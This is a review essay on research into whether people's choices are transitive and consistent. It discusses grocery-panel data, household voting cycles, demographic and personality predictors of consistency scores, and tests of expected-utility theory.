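If the household had bought both the coffee and the wine on sale for 30 kroner, no draw could have made either product look like a cheaper alternative to the other. A household that always buys at the lowest recorded price will score well whatever its preferences are. The efficiency index may therefore partly measure how good people are at finding bargains, which would fit the higher scores of people who worry about money and plan their shopping, and the lower scores of people with high incomes.

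Crawford and Polisson proposed a test that needs no drawn prices. It checks whether any values for the missing prices would make the purchases fit a single utility function. In their example, a shopper buys five units of one good and two of another at prices of 5 and 4, and later buys two of the first and five of the second when both cost 4. The first time, she spends 33 when the other basket would have cost 30, and the second time the two baskets cost the same. She buys none of a third good on either occasion, so these choices contradict each other whatever its price.

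This test can detect very little in data like the Danish records. A missing price can be as high as necessary, so we can be sure Thursday's basket was affordable on Monday only if the household also bought every product in it on Monday. In a cycle, each basket's products must all appear in the previous basket in the cycle, so every basket must contain exactly the same products. Two goods are not enough for a separate indirect violation, so the test could find one only among three or more days on which the household bought the same set of at least three products. That must be rare for households that buy eight of 488 products at a time. Almost all of the 7.7 percent therefore depends on the drawn prices.

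### Cycles from joint choices

Nearly two-thirds of the Danish households have more than one member, and a family can make cyclic choices just as an electorate can. Suppose Nora, her husband and their daughter share one dish at the canteen and choose it by vote.

| Family member | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nora | Curry | Pasta | Soup |
| Husband | Pasta | Soup | Curry |
| Daughter | Soup | Curry | Pasta |

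On Monday they can afford curry or pasta, and curry wins by two votes to one. Pasta beats soup on Tuesday and soup beats curry on Wednesday, again by two to one. Nora made the same purchases alone in the earlier example. Two people who take turns can also produce this record, for example if Nora decides on Monday and Tuesday and her husband decides on Wednesday.

Smeulders, Cherchye and colleagues (2014), in *Transitive preferences in multi-member households*, worked out when a household's purchases can show that its members' preferences are intransitive. They assume that the members share the budget so that nobody could be better off without someone else being worse off, and that the researcher sees only the household's total purchases. If there are at least as many members as goods, no purchases can show that the members' preferences are intransitive, because the researcher can always suppose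 that each person consumes only one good and wants as much of it as possible, which is consistent with any record of purchases.

Transitivity becomes testable when there is one more good than there are household members. Smeulders and colleagues construct an example in which a couple makes four purchases of three goods. Some ways of dividing the goods avoid direct violations for both partners, but none gives both partners transitive preferences. Whether transitivity can be tested also depends on what is known about who consumes what. If each member has one good that nobody else uses and they share only one other good, checking for indirect violations adds nothing to checking for direct ones.

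Danish households have about two members and buy hundreds of products, so in principle a researcher could test the members' preferences separately. Crawford and Pless instead treat each household as one person, so a transitivity failure in a family of four is weak evidence about any one member's preferences. They keep the larger households because the panel is representative only at the household level and because earlier studies included them.

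Joint decisions do not seem to raise the average incidence much. It is 0.5 percentage points lower in households with more than one person than among people who live alone, with a standard error of 0.3. This is only weak evidence, because couples who take turns deciding also contradict each other directly, and severe direct violations can hide cycles. A regression on the roughly 600 people who live alone would avoid this problem, but Crawford and Pless do not report one.

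Larger households also complicate the personality results, because only the main shopper answers the questionnaire. The regression relates the shopper's impulsivity or worries to purchases that may reflect a partner's requests or a child's tastes. The coefficient for women compares households whose main shopper is a woman with those whose main shopper is a man, rather than women and men in general.

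### Daily shopping and changing needs

Crawford and Pless treat each shopping day as a separate decision and assume that what a household wants that day doesn't depend on what it already has. In practice, people buy what they have run out of. A household might buy coffee on Monday although detergent is on sale, because it has no coffee left, and detergent on Thursday although coffee is on sale, because it now has plenty of coffee. These purchases seem to contradict each other if we ignore what the household had at home, even though its preferences are consistent. When several products run out in turn, the purchases can form a longer cycle, much as Jim's advisor seemed to have cyclic preferences because her ranking of meeting places changed with the day of the week.

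Crawford and Pless reply that their approach doesn't require a household to aim for the same level of utility on a day it buys paper towels and a day it buys soap. The household can therefore want to spend more on some days, but the approach doesn't allow for changes in which products it needs.

Monthly totals would smooth out much of this variation, but they would also average away real mistakes. Crawford and Pless therefore prefer daily data, though neither choice is clearly right. Their efficiency scores are about half those of the monthly studies, so how purchases are grouped may affect the scores more than any characteristic in the regression.

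Supermarket scores may not measure a lasting trait. In *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared two years of monthly spending on meat and vegetables by 1,055 customers of a Chinese supermarket chain with the same customers' choices in an experiment. In the experiment, each customer made 22 decisions about dividing tokens between two accounts, only one of which would pay out. People who were consistent in one setting were no more likely to be consistent in the other.

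Even within the supermarket, a customer's consistency scores for different kinds of food or different periods were only weakly to moderately correlated. Season, time of day and discounts influenced how consistent the purchases were. Chen and colleagues used only two goods in their main comparison, so their results concern direct violations, not transitivity. But if a household's score depends this much on when and where it shops, one year of purchases gives a noisy estimate of how consistent its members usually are, and questionnaire answers are unlikely to predict that score well.

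## Age, education, income, sex and thinking style as predictors

Children give intransitive answers much more often than adults. No other characteristic predicts intransitivity nearly as well, and studies have found opposite effects for sex, income and worry. Few researchers have related transitivity itself to people's characteristics. Most have used a measure of general consistency, such as the Afriat efficiency index, which also falls when two choices contradict each other directly. Older people could therefore score lower on such an index without giving more intransitive answers than younger people.

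### Children and colors

The largest differences come from experiments in which people chose their favorite from pairs of colored squares. Bradbury and Ross (1990) reviewed this work and ran two new studies in *The effects of novelty and choice materials on the intransitivity of preferences*. The blog post *Intransitivity Experiments and Irrationality* (erasmuse, 2004), which relies on someone else's summary, gives figures for about 500 people who chose among three colors.

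| Age | People who made intransitive choices |
|---|---|
| 4 | 83% |
| 7 | 78% |
| 10 | 52% |
| 11 | 37% |
| Adults | 13% |

How surprising these rates of intransitivity are depends on how many chances each child had to produce a cycle. With one triad, a child who guessed would produce a cycle 25 percent of the time, so mistakes alone could not explain the results for any group of children. But the children saw the colors in various combinations and sequences. Over six separate rounds, a child who guessed would produce at least one cycle 82 percent of the time, almost exactly the rate among four-year-olds.

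Bradbury and Ross offer a more specific explanation, that young children like novelty. Suppose a girl is shown red and blue and picks blue. Shown blue and green, she picks green because it is new. Shown green and red, she picks red because she has not seen it for a while. Her choices form a cycle, with blue over red, green over blue, and red over green. If she had picked red at the start, her choices would have formed a ranking. So a child who picks at random from the first pair and by novelty afterward produces a cycle half the time, twice as often as a child who picks at random every time.

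This child makes no mistakes, but she also has no lasting cyclic preference among colors. The color she wants depends on what she has just seen, much as the choice of Jim's advisor depended on where she was teaching.

In new studies, Bradbury and Ross used pictures instead of colors. Children aged six, eight and ten responded to line drawings much as earlier groups responded to colors. Adults shown photographs of faces avoided novelty and were far less intransitive than earlier findings suggested. Intransitivity therefore depends on the material as well as on age.

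The blogger doubts that people asked about colored squares care what they answer. An adult may pick an arbitrary order and stick to it for the session, because adults dislike being caught in a contradiction. If so, part of the decline in intransitivity with age reflects a growing wish to look consistent rather than more settled preferences, and the percentages don't rule this out.

### Older adults

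Park and colleagues made the only direct comparison of transitivity across adult age groups. Their study was small, and they found weak evidence that the older group violated transitivity more often. They also estimated how decision strategies were distributed within each group, and in that analysis the two groups looked similar.

Experiments on general consistency have had more participants. In *Consistency in simple vs. complex choices by younger and older adults* (2019), Brocas, Carrillo and colleagues gave both age groups a simple task with two goods and a harder one with three. The older adults did as well as the younger ones with two goods, but with three they violated a version of GARP more often and more seriously.

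Older people's violations with three goods may reflect the difficulty of the task rather than trouble with transitivity in particular. Indirect violations can occur without direct ones only when there are at least three goods, but a third good also makes every choice harder, and the violations with three goods include direct ones. Scores on tests of working memory and IQ were related to consistency only in the three-good task, which suggests that difficulty matters.

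The best-known evidence on age comes from *Who Is (More) Rational?* by Choi, Kariv and colleagues, a 2013 working paper that the *American Economic Review* published in 2014. They recruited 1,182 adults from the CentERpanel, an online panel designed to represent the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. Each participant divided a budget between two accounts 25 times, at randomly drawn prices. Each account had an even chance of being the one that paid out. The computer then picked one of the 25 choices and paid the participant for it at 25 euro cents a point.

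The average efficiency index was 0.881, compared with 0.954 for students and staff at Berkeley who made 50 such choices. Because there were only two goods, these scores measure consistency in general.

A participant can also be consistent and still choose badly. Someone who puts every point in the first account, whatever the prices, has an index of 1, but would do better to put everything in the cheaper account, because the two are equally likely to pay out. To detect such behavior, Choi and colleagues added a mirror image of every choice, with the two accounts swapped, and recalculated the index for all 50 choices. The average fell to 0.733.

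The table shows how both scores varied with personal characteristics. The comparison groups are men, people under 35, people with only primary or lower secondary education, households with a gross monthly income under €2,500, and people without a partner. A dash means the p-value is above 0.1.

| Characteristic | Efficiency index | p below | Index with mirror images | p below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
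| Woman | −0.024 | 0.01 | −0.011 | – |
| Age 35–49 | −0.016 | – | −0.007 | – |
| Age 50–64 | −0.052 | 0.01 | −0.077 | 0.01 |
| Age 65 and over | −0.051 | 0.05 | −0.081 | 0.05 |
| Medium education | 0.009 | – | 0.021 | – |
| High education | 0.026 | 0.05 | 0.060 | 0.01 |
| Income €2,500–3,499 | 0.026 | 0.05 | 0.026 | – |
| Income €3,500–4,999 | 0.020 | – | 0.006 | – |
| Income €5,000 or more | 0.033 | 0.05 | 0.017 | – |
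| Has a partner | −0.026 | 0.05 | −0.023 | – |
| R² | 0.068 | | 0.058 | |

Age has the largest coefficient. People over 50 scored about five points lower than people under 35, and eight points lower when the mirror images were included. But all the predictors together, including occupation and number of children, account for only 6.8 percent of the variation in the first score.

Another 190 people logged in to the experiment and then quit. Of these, 46 percent were 65 or older, compared with 20 percent of those who finished. If the people who quit would have scored badly, the true age gap is larger than the table shows. Choi and colleagues corrected for this with a statistical model of who took part, and the coefficients barely changed. The correction assumes that consistency is unrelated to how many earlier questionnaires a panel member had completed. That may not be true, since people who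 answer every questionnaire may also answer more carefully.

The lower scores of people over 65 in the Dutch panel could also reflect their generation rather than their age. They grew up with less schooling and no computers, and might have scored just as low at 30. *Sources of Lower Financial Decision Making Ability at Older Ages*, a follow-up with panel data on more than 4,000 members, contains no evidence that the age difference was generational, and little evidence that other cognitive decline or poor health caused it.

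Other studies do not show the same decline. In Chen and colleagues' regressions on Chinese supermarket customers, the oldest, born before about 1970, did not differ significantly from those born in 1990 or later, either in the experiment or in the supermarket. In three studies of hypothetical supermarket discount cards, college students sometimes chose a card from a set of three that they would have rejected if offered only that card and one of the others. Older adults did not. This kind of inconsistency is different from a cycle, but the result suggests that experience can make up for some of what people lose with age.

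Poorer memory could lead older people to have more cycles if people avoid cycles by remembering their earlier answers. *Evidence for hippocampal dependence of value-based decisions* tested whether memory prevents cycles in people with and without damage to the medial temporal lobe, a part of the brain that is important for memory. If it did, triads completed late in the session should have been intransitive less often. There was no such trend (p = 0.43), and the two groups did not differ in this respect. This fits the researchers' preferred explanation, that people make random errors when they work out how much they like each option.

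### Education, income and ethnicity

In the Dutch panel, people with a vocational college or university education scored 2.6 points higher than the least educated group on the first score and 6 points higher on the second, which includes the mirror images. The gap between the richest and poorest groups shrank from 3.3 points on the first score to a statistically insignificant 1.7 points on the second. Education therefore seems to be the more reliable predictor, at least of how well people handle an abstract financial task.

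In eight surveys in which people chose between hypothetical options, Özdemir and colleagues similarly found that white, higher-income and better-educated women were less likely to fail consistency tests. They summarize these characteristics as a single profile, so it is unclear how much each one contributes. The result also concerns consistency in general, not just intransitivity. Researchers can test consistency in such surveys with triads, but they also repeat questions or include a question in which one option is better in every respect. Someone who picks the worse option in that last kind of question has probably not read it, and the choice does not reveal a cycle.

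Among the studies here, only Özdemir and colleagues offer evidence of an ethnic difference, because the 14 Californians who voted against their stated preference were too few to show one.

Other studies found little or no effect of education. *For Love or Reward?* reports an experiment in which people divided money between themselves and either a parent or a stranger. About nine in ten satisfied GARP perfectly, and neither age nor education affected the chance of doing so. Chen and colleagues found no significant effect of education on efficiency in either setting. In their experiment, higher-income customers did better only on a stricter measure that, like the Dutch mirror images, penalizes choices that are worse whatever a person's attitude to risk. The Danish education coefficients for transitivity were all close to zero, although the richest households had somewhat fewer transitivity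 failures than the poorest.

Grocery records leave little room for large differences between groups. Chen and colleagues cite average efficiency scores from the two American studies that found much higher scores than the Danish ones. The average was 0.976 in Echenique, Lee and Shum's 2011 study and 0.99 in Dean and Martin's 2016 study. With an average of 0.99, even if two-thirds of the households scored a perfect 1, the remaining third would average 0.97.

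These high scores may overstate how consistent American shoppers are. Choi and colleagues point out that grocery data can have little power to detect violations, because what a shopper can afford in one period may include nearly everything she could afford in another. Both studies also had to simplify prices. Echenique and colleagues assumed that every customer faced the same price for an item, and Dean and Martin assumed that all items in a category had the same price.

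Income may also be a result of consistency instead of a cause. Choi and colleagues studied 517 Dutch households and found that wealth was about 18 percent higher for each standard deviation increase in the efficiency index of the person who managed the household's finances, after controlling for income, education, occupation and family structure. The estimate hardly changed when they also controlled for past income, attitudes to risk or a conscientiousness score.

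People who choose consistently in the experiment may also manage their money well. If so, they may also earn more, and a regression of consistency on income would reverse cause and effect. Choi and colleagues measured consistency only once, after people had built up most of their wealth, so we can't tell from their data whether this interpretation is right.

### Sex

The evidence on sex is the most contradictory. In the Dutch panel, women scored 2.4 points lower than men, but with the mirror images the gap was only 1.1 points and not significant. In *For Love or Reward?*, 97 percent of men and 87 percent of women passed GARP when the other person was a stranger, and 94 percent of men and 86 percent of women passed when it was a parent. In the Chinese experiment, the difference in efficiency between men and women was zero to three decimal places. In the supermarket, women scored 0.9 points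 lower, with a p-value between 0.05 and 0.1.

These results all concern general consistency. On transitivity itself, women do as well as men or better. Bradbury and Ross found that girls and women liked novelty more than boys and men did when choosing colors, but were no more intransitive. With line drawings, the children showed no sex difference. In Denmark, households with a woman as the main shopper had slightly fewer transitivity failures, even though they had lower efficiency scores.

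In the health surveys, unlike the other studies of general consistency, women failed fewer tests than men. The tasks may explain the difference. Many people do badly at dividing a budget between two accounts on a screen, even when they try, because the problem is unfamiliar and involves numbers. People mostly fail a survey's consistency test because they are not paying attention. Women could be a little less practiced at the budget task and a little more conscientious in surveys, though none of these studies tested that explanation.

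### Thinking style

Sleboda and Sokolowska (2017), in *Measurements of Rationality*, related transitivity to two measures of thinking style. The first was the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of three problems that each have a tempting wrong answer. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people think of ten cents as the ball's price, but it costs five. The second was the rational scale of the Rational-Experiential Inventory, a questionnaire that covers, among other things, whether people enjoy problems that need hard thinking.

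The study took place online with 209 Polish-speaking volunteers, most of them in their twenties and thirties and nearly two-thirds with a master's degree. In each of 26 questions, they helped an imaginary friend choose between two options. Each option had scores from 0 to 100 on three attributes, which the friend considered equally important. For 105 participants, the options were apartments, and the attributes were rent, location and neighborhood. The other 104 saw the same scores with no description of what the options were.

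The choices included seven triads. In one of them, the options scored as follows:

| Option | First attribute | Second attribute | Third attribute | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 20 | 40 | 150 |
| B | 50 | 50 | 50 | 150 |
| C | 70 | 30 | 60 | 160 |

About 52 percent of participants had no cycle in any of the seven triads. The share was 57 percent in the group with unnamed options and 47 percent in the group with apartments. Someone who tossed a coin for every choice would have no cycles only 13 percent of the time. People with a ranking would produce the 52 percent figure if they answered against it about one time in ten.

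Sleboda and Sokolowska then regressed the number of transitive triads on each measure of thinking style. The table shows the coefficients with their 95 percent confidence intervals.

| Measure | Unnamed options | Apartments |
|---|---|---|
| Rational scale, per point | 0.036 (0.012 to 0.061) | −0.002 (−0.029 to 0.026) |
| Cognitive Reflection Test, per correct answer | 0.181 (0.043 to 0.320) | −0.057 (−0.192 to 0.079) |

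Among people who saw unnamed options, those who solved all three problems averaged about half a transitive triad more than those who solved none. By a rough calculation from the standard errors, each measure accounted for 6 to 8 percent of the variation in that group. Among people who chose apartments, neither measure predicted the number of transitive triads. The paper's p-value of 0.01 for the rational scale in the apartment group must be a misprint, because the interval is almost centered on zero. The differences between the two groups are only just large enough to make chance an unlikely explanation.

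The result is harder to interpret because Sleboda and Sokolowska dropped the six participants with the fewest transitive triads, who were probably the least attentive, and tested the two measures in separate regressions. The measures correlated at 0.36 among people who saw the unnamed options, so an association with either one could be due to the other.

The larger difficulty is that these triads are poorly suited to finding intransitive preferences. Consider how different people might choose among the three options above:

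- Someone who adds up the scores prefers C and is indifferent between A and B.
- Someone who wants at least 50 on every attribute prefers B and is indifferent between A and C.
- Someone who looks only at the first attribute ranks A first, C second and B third.
- Someone who follows the two-out-of-three rule, like May's students, ranks C first, B second and A third.

None of these people can produce a cycle, even when they have to guess between two options they like equally. Five of the other triads contain the same scores with the attributes in a different order, and the seventh doesn't produce a cycle under any of these rules either. A participant with a cycle must therefore have made a mistake, switched rules or used a more unusual rule.

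Thinking style probably predicted how steadily people applied a rule. The instructions encouraged participants to treat the task as a test. Participants learned that one option was always better and that the three people in each group with the most correct choices would win a gift card worth 300 złoty, about $80. People who like hard problems and are good at them would probably do well on such a test, particularly when the options were only numbers.

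Sleboda and Sokolowska also sorted participants by the rule they seemed to use. The share with no cycles was 77 percent among those who wanted every attribute to be satisfactory, 66 percent among those who added up the scores, 40 percent among those who went by a single attribute, and 30 percent among those who followed no rule consistently. The comparison is partly circular, because the researchers used many of the same choices to identify the rules and to count the cycles. Someone who gave erratic answers would tend to fall into the last group and also to have cycles.

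Other experiments suggest that how people approach a choice matters, as well as their usual thinking style. In four experiments with pairs of products, participants made more transitive choices when they thought about why they would buy each product instead of how they would use it, and when they were choosing for the distant future. Sleboda and Sokolowska describe an experiment by Ayal and coauthors in which putting people in an analytical frame of mind made them more transitive in analytical tasks, and an intuitive frame of mind did the same for intuitive tasks. This suggests that analytical thinking doesn't make people more transitive in every task, which would fit the lack of any effect for apartments.

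The Cognitive Reflection Test also predicts general consistency, though weakly. Among 467 members of the Dutch panel who took the test, its correlation with the efficiency index was 0.193, so the two shared about 4 percent of their variation. In the Chinese experiment, the number of correct answers on a seven-question intelligence test had no significant relationship with the efficiency index. However, participants who answered more questions correctly tended to score higher on the measure that penalizes plainly inferior choices.

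### Personality

The Danish study is the only one here that relates personality to transitivity itself. Its clearest result was that impulsive shoppers had slightly more transitivity failures. Chen and colleagues instead related the "Big Five" personality traits (conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness, openness and neuroticism) to the efficiency index.

| Trait | Experiment | p below | Supermarket | p below |
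|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | 0.002 | – | −0.002 | – |
| Extraversion | 0.000 | – | 0.001 | – |
| Agreeableness | −0.003 | – | 0.000 | – |
| Openness | −0.003 | 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.1 |
| Neuroticism | −0.004 | 0.01 | 0.000 | – |

More neurotic customers, who tend to be anxious and easily upset, were a little less consistent in the experiment but not in the supermarket. In Denmark, stress and financial worries were associated with higher efficiency. The results may differ because the Danish shoppers were buying their own groceries. Worry may make people watch prices when they shop, while an unfamiliar task on a screen may make anxious people nervous.

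Conscientiousness did not predict inconsistency in either country, which is surprising if inconsistency comes mostly from carelessness. But the Chinese questionnaire measured all five traits with only ten questions, so its scores, like the Danish impulsivity score, may be too noisy to show a weak relationship.

How often people shopped was the strongest predictor in the supermarket data, ahead of any personality trait. Customers who bought meat or vegetables on ten more days a month had an efficiency index about 2.4 points higher. Chen and colleagues attribute this to experience. But frequent shoppers' monthly averages also include more purchases, so a single odd purchase affects their scores less.

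### Is consistency a lasting trait?

Regressions on age or personality make sense only if people differ in some lasting way. Nitsch, Lüpken and colleagues (2022) tested whether they do in *On the reliability of individual economic rationality measurements*, using eight data sets with more than 1,600 participants in total. They calculated the intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between people. By a common standard, a value below 0.5 is poor, 0.5 to 0.75 is moderate, and above 0.75 is good.

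In their main replication, 148 people made 40 decisions about sharing money with their best friend, then repeated them in the same session. They did this with three different screen layouts. The correlation between the first and second efficiency scores ranged from 0.43 to 0.52, depending on the layout, and scores from different layouts were correlated at about 0.4. So even within an hour or so, and with the same kind of decision, about half or more of the variation in scores did not reflect lasting differences between people.

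Nitsch and colleagues also reanalyzed published experiments, mostly by splitting each person's choices into two halves and comparing the scores.

| Experiment | Intraclass correlation of the efficiency index |
|---|---|
| Choi and coauthors, Dutch panel | 0.50 |
| Nitsch and coauthors, earlier experiment | 0.48 |
| Ahn and coauthors, three accounts | 0.41 |
| Choi and coauthors, Berkeley | 0.26 |
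| Kurtz-David and coauthors | 0.18 |

The third row shows the California experiment, which had 154 participants and was the only one that could detect indirect violations separately. Few participants had any, so a score based on those violations alone would probably be even less reliable.

These figures understate the reliability of a full experiment, because each half has only half of the choices. If the index behaved like an average of the two halves, the Dutch figure would rise from 0.50 to about 0.67. Nitsch and colleagues attribute the low figures mainly to most people scoring high, which leaves little difference between individuals to measure. The low figures therefore don't mean that people choose at random.

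An unreliable outcome measure leaves the coefficients in a linear regression unbiased, but it makes them less precise and limits how much variation the predictors can explain. If two-thirds of the variation in the Dutch scores is stable, the characteristics in the regression, including age, education, income and sex, account for only about a tenth of the lasting differences in consistency.

Chen and colleagues found almost no correlation between customers' scores in the experiment and in the supermarket, although the averages were almost the same (0.941 and 0.946). They also tested whether each customer's choices fitted a utility function better than randomly reshuffled choices did. In the experiment 77 percent of customers passed this test, compared with 23 percent in the supermarket. Customers who passed in the experiment were no more likely than the others to pass in the supermarket.

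Consistency carried over better between similar tasks. Another 302 customers made decisions about risk, sharing money and buying food, all on the same kind of screen. The correlations between their consistency scores in the three tasks ranged from 0.25 to 0.41, compared with 0.11 to 0.19 between supermarket scores from different years.

Unreliable scores make any correlation look smaller, so the two kinds of consistency may still be related despite the near-zero result. If the experimental score has a reliability of 0.5, like the Dutch one, and the supermarket score has a reliability of 0.15, in line with the correlations between years, a true correlation of 0.2 would appear as about 0.05. That is too small to distinguish from zero with 1,055 people. A general ability to choose well would create a strong link, which should have been visible.

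### Where the signs disagree

The table shows the results for each predictor. A plus sign means that people with more of the characteristic were more coherent, a minus sign means they were less coherent, and a zero means there was no clear relationship. "Weak" marks results that are only suggestive.

| Predictor | Transitivity itself | Consistency in general | Could differences in care explain it? |
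|---|---|---|---|
| Growing up | + Bradbury and Ross | | Partly, but novelty also plays a role |
| Old age | Weak − Park and colleagues; weak − Crawford and Pless | − Choi and colleagues; − Crawford and Pless; − with three goods and 0 with two, Brocas and colleagues; 0 Chen and colleagues | Yes, especially in hard tasks |
| Education | 0 Crawford and Pless | + Choi and colleagues; + Özdemir and colleagues; 0 Chen and colleagues; 0 *For Love or Reward?* | Yes |
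| Income | + Crawford and Pless | + Choi and colleagues; + Özdemir and colleagues; 0 Chen and colleagues; weak − Crawford and Pless | Yes in surveys and experiments, not for the Danish reversal |
| Being a woman | 0 Bradbury and Ross; + Crawford and Pless | + Özdemir and colleagues; − Choi and colleagues; − *For Love or Reward?*; − Crawford and Pless; 0 or weak − Chen and colleagues | Only if care varies with the task |
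| Being white | | + Özdemir and colleagues | Yes |
| Cognitive reflection | + for unnamed options and 0 for apartments, Sleboda and Sokolowska | + Choi and colleagues | Yes |
| Enjoying hard thinking | + for unnamed options and 0 for apartments, Sleboda and Sokolowska | | Yes |
| Worry or neuroticism | + for money worries and 0 for stress, Crawford and Pless | + Crawford and Pless; − in the experiment and 0 in the supermarket, Chen and colleagues | Only if care varies with the task |
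| Impulsive shopping | − Crawford and Pless | 0 Crawford and Pless | Possibly |

Differences in how carefully people answer could explain most of the associations that have the same direction across studies. Older people, less educated people and people who score low on the Cognitive Reflection Test may make more mistakes, especially in unfamiliar tasks with numbers. Andersson and colleagues let the amount of random error vary between people and found that those with lower cognitive ability made more mistakes.

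There is also some direct evidence of carelessness in the Dutch panel, from a separate experiment in which other researchers estimated how often each member chose at random instead of following a preference. Among the 624 people in both experiments, those who chose at random less often tended to have a higher efficiency index, but the correlation was only 0.178. Either the two experiments measured carelessness poorly, or carelessness in one task is only weakly related to carelessness in another.

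Differences in care don't easily explain predictors whose effects change direction between studies. Women failed fewer tests than men in the health surveys, scored lower in the Dutch experiment, and did better or worse in the Danish data depending on the measure. Results for people who worry are also mixed. Care could explain these results only if it varied with the task, as the near-zero correlation between consistency in the experiment and in the supermarket in China suggests it does.

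## What the evidence means for expected-utility models

Expected utility requires more than transitive preferences, and surveys designed only to detect cycles do not test its other requirements. So even if carelessness causes most of the cycles in surveys, the theory may still describe people's choices poorly when they answer carefully.

### Consistent rankings that break expected utility

Nora chooses $3,000 for certain over an 80 percent chance of $4,000. She then chooses a 20 percent chance of $4,000 over a 25 percent chance of $3,000. Many people choose this way. The economist Maurice Allais used similar choices in 1953 to criticize expected utility.

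The second choice is a diluted version of the first. Three times in four she gets nothing whatever she picks, and otherwise she faces the first choice again. Independence therefore requires her to answer both questions the same way. If getting nothing has a utility of 0, her answers imply that:

- u($3,000) > 0.8 × u($4,000), from the first choice.
- 0.2 × u($4,000) > 0.25 × u($3,000), from the second. Multiplying by four gives 0.8 × u($4,000) > u($3,000).

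No utility numbers fit both of Nora's choices, yet those choices contain no cycle. Cumulative prospect theory, which Tversky and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman published in 1992, explains such choices by assuming that people distort probabilities. Suppose Nora treats an 80 percent chance as 61 percent, a 25 percent chance as 29 percent and a 20 percent chance as 26 percent, and multiplies each prize by its distorted probability.

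| Gamble | Average winnings | Nora's score |
|---|---|---|
| $3,000 for certain | $3,000 | 3,000 |
| 80% chance of $4,000 | $3,200 | 2,440 |
| 20% chance of $4,000 | $800 | 1,040 |
| 25% chance of $3,000 | $750 | 870 |

Someone who ranks gambles by giving each a single score can never produce a cycle, so she would pass every test of transitivity in this field. Dembo and colleagues point out that most alternatives to expected utility relax independence but keep such a ranking. A low count of cycles therefore supports these alternatives as much as it supports expected utility.

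Some departures from independence may have a different source. In *Risk and Rationality*, Bruhin, Manai and Santos-Pinto (2021) gave people Allais-type choices and found that distorted probabilities explained only part of the pattern. The value of a lottery also seemed to depend on what people compared it with, which can produce intransitive cycles, whereas distorted probabilities alone cannot.

Budget experiments confirm that people can have a consistent ranking without maximizing expected utility. *Approximate Expected Utility Rationalization*, by Echenique, Imai and Saito, reports many such people in three large experiments. Dembo and colleagues measured the gap between having a consistent ranking and maximizing expected utility for the 168 participants who divided tokens among three equally likely accounts. They calculated three versions of the efficiency index, each for a stricter model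 than the last.

| Model | Participants scoring above 0.95 |
|---|---|
| Any increasing utility function | 63% |
| A utility function that never favors a plainly worse lottery | 28% |
| Expected utility | 16% |

One way to fail the second test is to put more tokens in the more expensive of two accounts that are equally likely to pay out. For 85 percent of participants, the shortfall on the first two tests together was larger than the extra shortfall from requiring expected utility. A theory that relaxes only independence would therefore fix the smaller part of the problem for these participants.

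### Several axioms tested on the same people

Choosing between ready-made lotteries is easier than dividing a budget. Dohmen and Gerasimou (2024), in *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis*, gave 308 participants in the UK and Germany 15 menus of two, three or four lotteries. Each participant saw every menu five times, for a total of 75 choices, and got no feedback. One choice, drawn at random, was played for real money. Participants could decline to choose from a menu, but if that menu was drawn, they had to choose then and pay a fee of £0.50 or €0.50.

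Nine of the menus were pairs, and together they contained five triads built from these lotteries:

| Lottery | Chance of nothing | Other prizes | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 10% | 60% chance of 10, 30% chance of 20 | 12 |
| A2 | 20% | 50% chance of 10, 30% chance of 20 | 11 |
| D | 15% | 50% chance of 10, 35% chance of 20 | 12 |
| B1 | 25% | 30% chance of 10, 45% chance of 20 | 12 |
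| B2 | 25% | 40% chance of 9, 35% chance of 24 | 12 |

Each triad came up 1,540 times, once per participant in each round.

| Triad | Violations of transitivity | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| A1, D, A2 | 19 | 1.2% |
| A1, D, B2 | 79 | 5.1% |
| A1, B1, B2 | 97 | 6.3% |
| D, B1, B2 | 99 | 6.4% |
| A1, D, B1 | 136 | 8.8% |

The intransitive responses include cycles as well as cases where a participant chose A over B and B over C, then declined to choose between A and C.

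The lowest rate is easy to explain, because A2 is plainly worse than A1 and D. The highest rate, 8.8 percent, puzzled Dohmen and Gerasimou. A1, D and B1 have the same average and differ only in risk, so anyone who consistently dislikes risk should rank them easily. Dohmen and Gerasimou suggest that some participants don't care about risk and were guessing. But guessing produces a cycle only a quarter of the time, so about a third of the answers would have to be guesses, and only one of the 53 participants who fitted expected utility in all 75 choices was indifferent to risk. Mistakes could also explain the rate, because the lotteries are very similar. A1 and D differ by only five percentage points in the chance of getting nothing, and an error rate of about 10 percent would be enough to produce 8.8 percent.

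Participants became more consistent with practice.

| Participants who | First round | Last round |
|---|---|---|
| Violated transitivity at least once | 25% | 12% |
| Violated independence | 32% | 25% |
| Picked a plainly worse lottery | 7% | 3% |
| Fitted a strict ranking in all 15 choices | 34% | 57.5% |
| Fitted expected utility in all 15 choices | 24% | 40% |

The rates for transitivity and independence are not directly comparable, because participants had five chances per round to violate transitivity and one to violate independence. Someone who tossed a coin for every pair would violate transitivity at least once 72 percent of the time and independence 50 percent of the time. Compared with coin-tossing, participants did much better on transitivity than on independence.

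The independence test was hard, though. Participants chose between B1 and B2, and between diluted versions that gave B1 or B2 half of the time and nothing otherwise. They declined to choose between the diluted versions 192 times and between the originals 59 times. So in at least 133 cases, a participant chose from the original pair and declined to choose from the diluted pair, which counts as a violation. These cases make up about three in ten violations of independence. The rest amount to at most 19 percent of the tests, and an error rate of 11 percent would produce that many even if nobody's preferences violated independence.

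The last two rows of the table bear most directly on expected utility. In the last round, 177 participants made choices that fitted a ranking, but the choices of 54 of them, about three in ten, did not fit expected utility.

The improvement may have come from participants working out what they liked or from their settling on routine answers. The average time per choice fell from 21 to 8 seconds, which fits both explanations. At the end, the researchers asked participants which lottery they now preferred in each pair where their first and last choices differed, without saying which choice was which. Participants picked their last choice 71 percent of the time. This slightly favors the explanation that they had worked out what they liked, though they may just have remembered the recent answer better.

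### What allowing for indifference changes

Someone who is indifferent between two lotteries may reasonably pick one today and the other tomorrow. To allow for this, Dohmen and Gerasimou pooled each participant's five answers to a menu and treated all the lotteries the person picked from it as equally good.

| Participants who fitted, over all 75 choices | Without indifference | With indifference allowed |
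|---|---|---|
| A stable ranking | 34 (11%) | 80 (26%) |
| Expected utility | 32 (10%) | 53 (17%) |

More than half of the people with a stable ranking would have looked irrational if the researchers had insisted on strict preferences.

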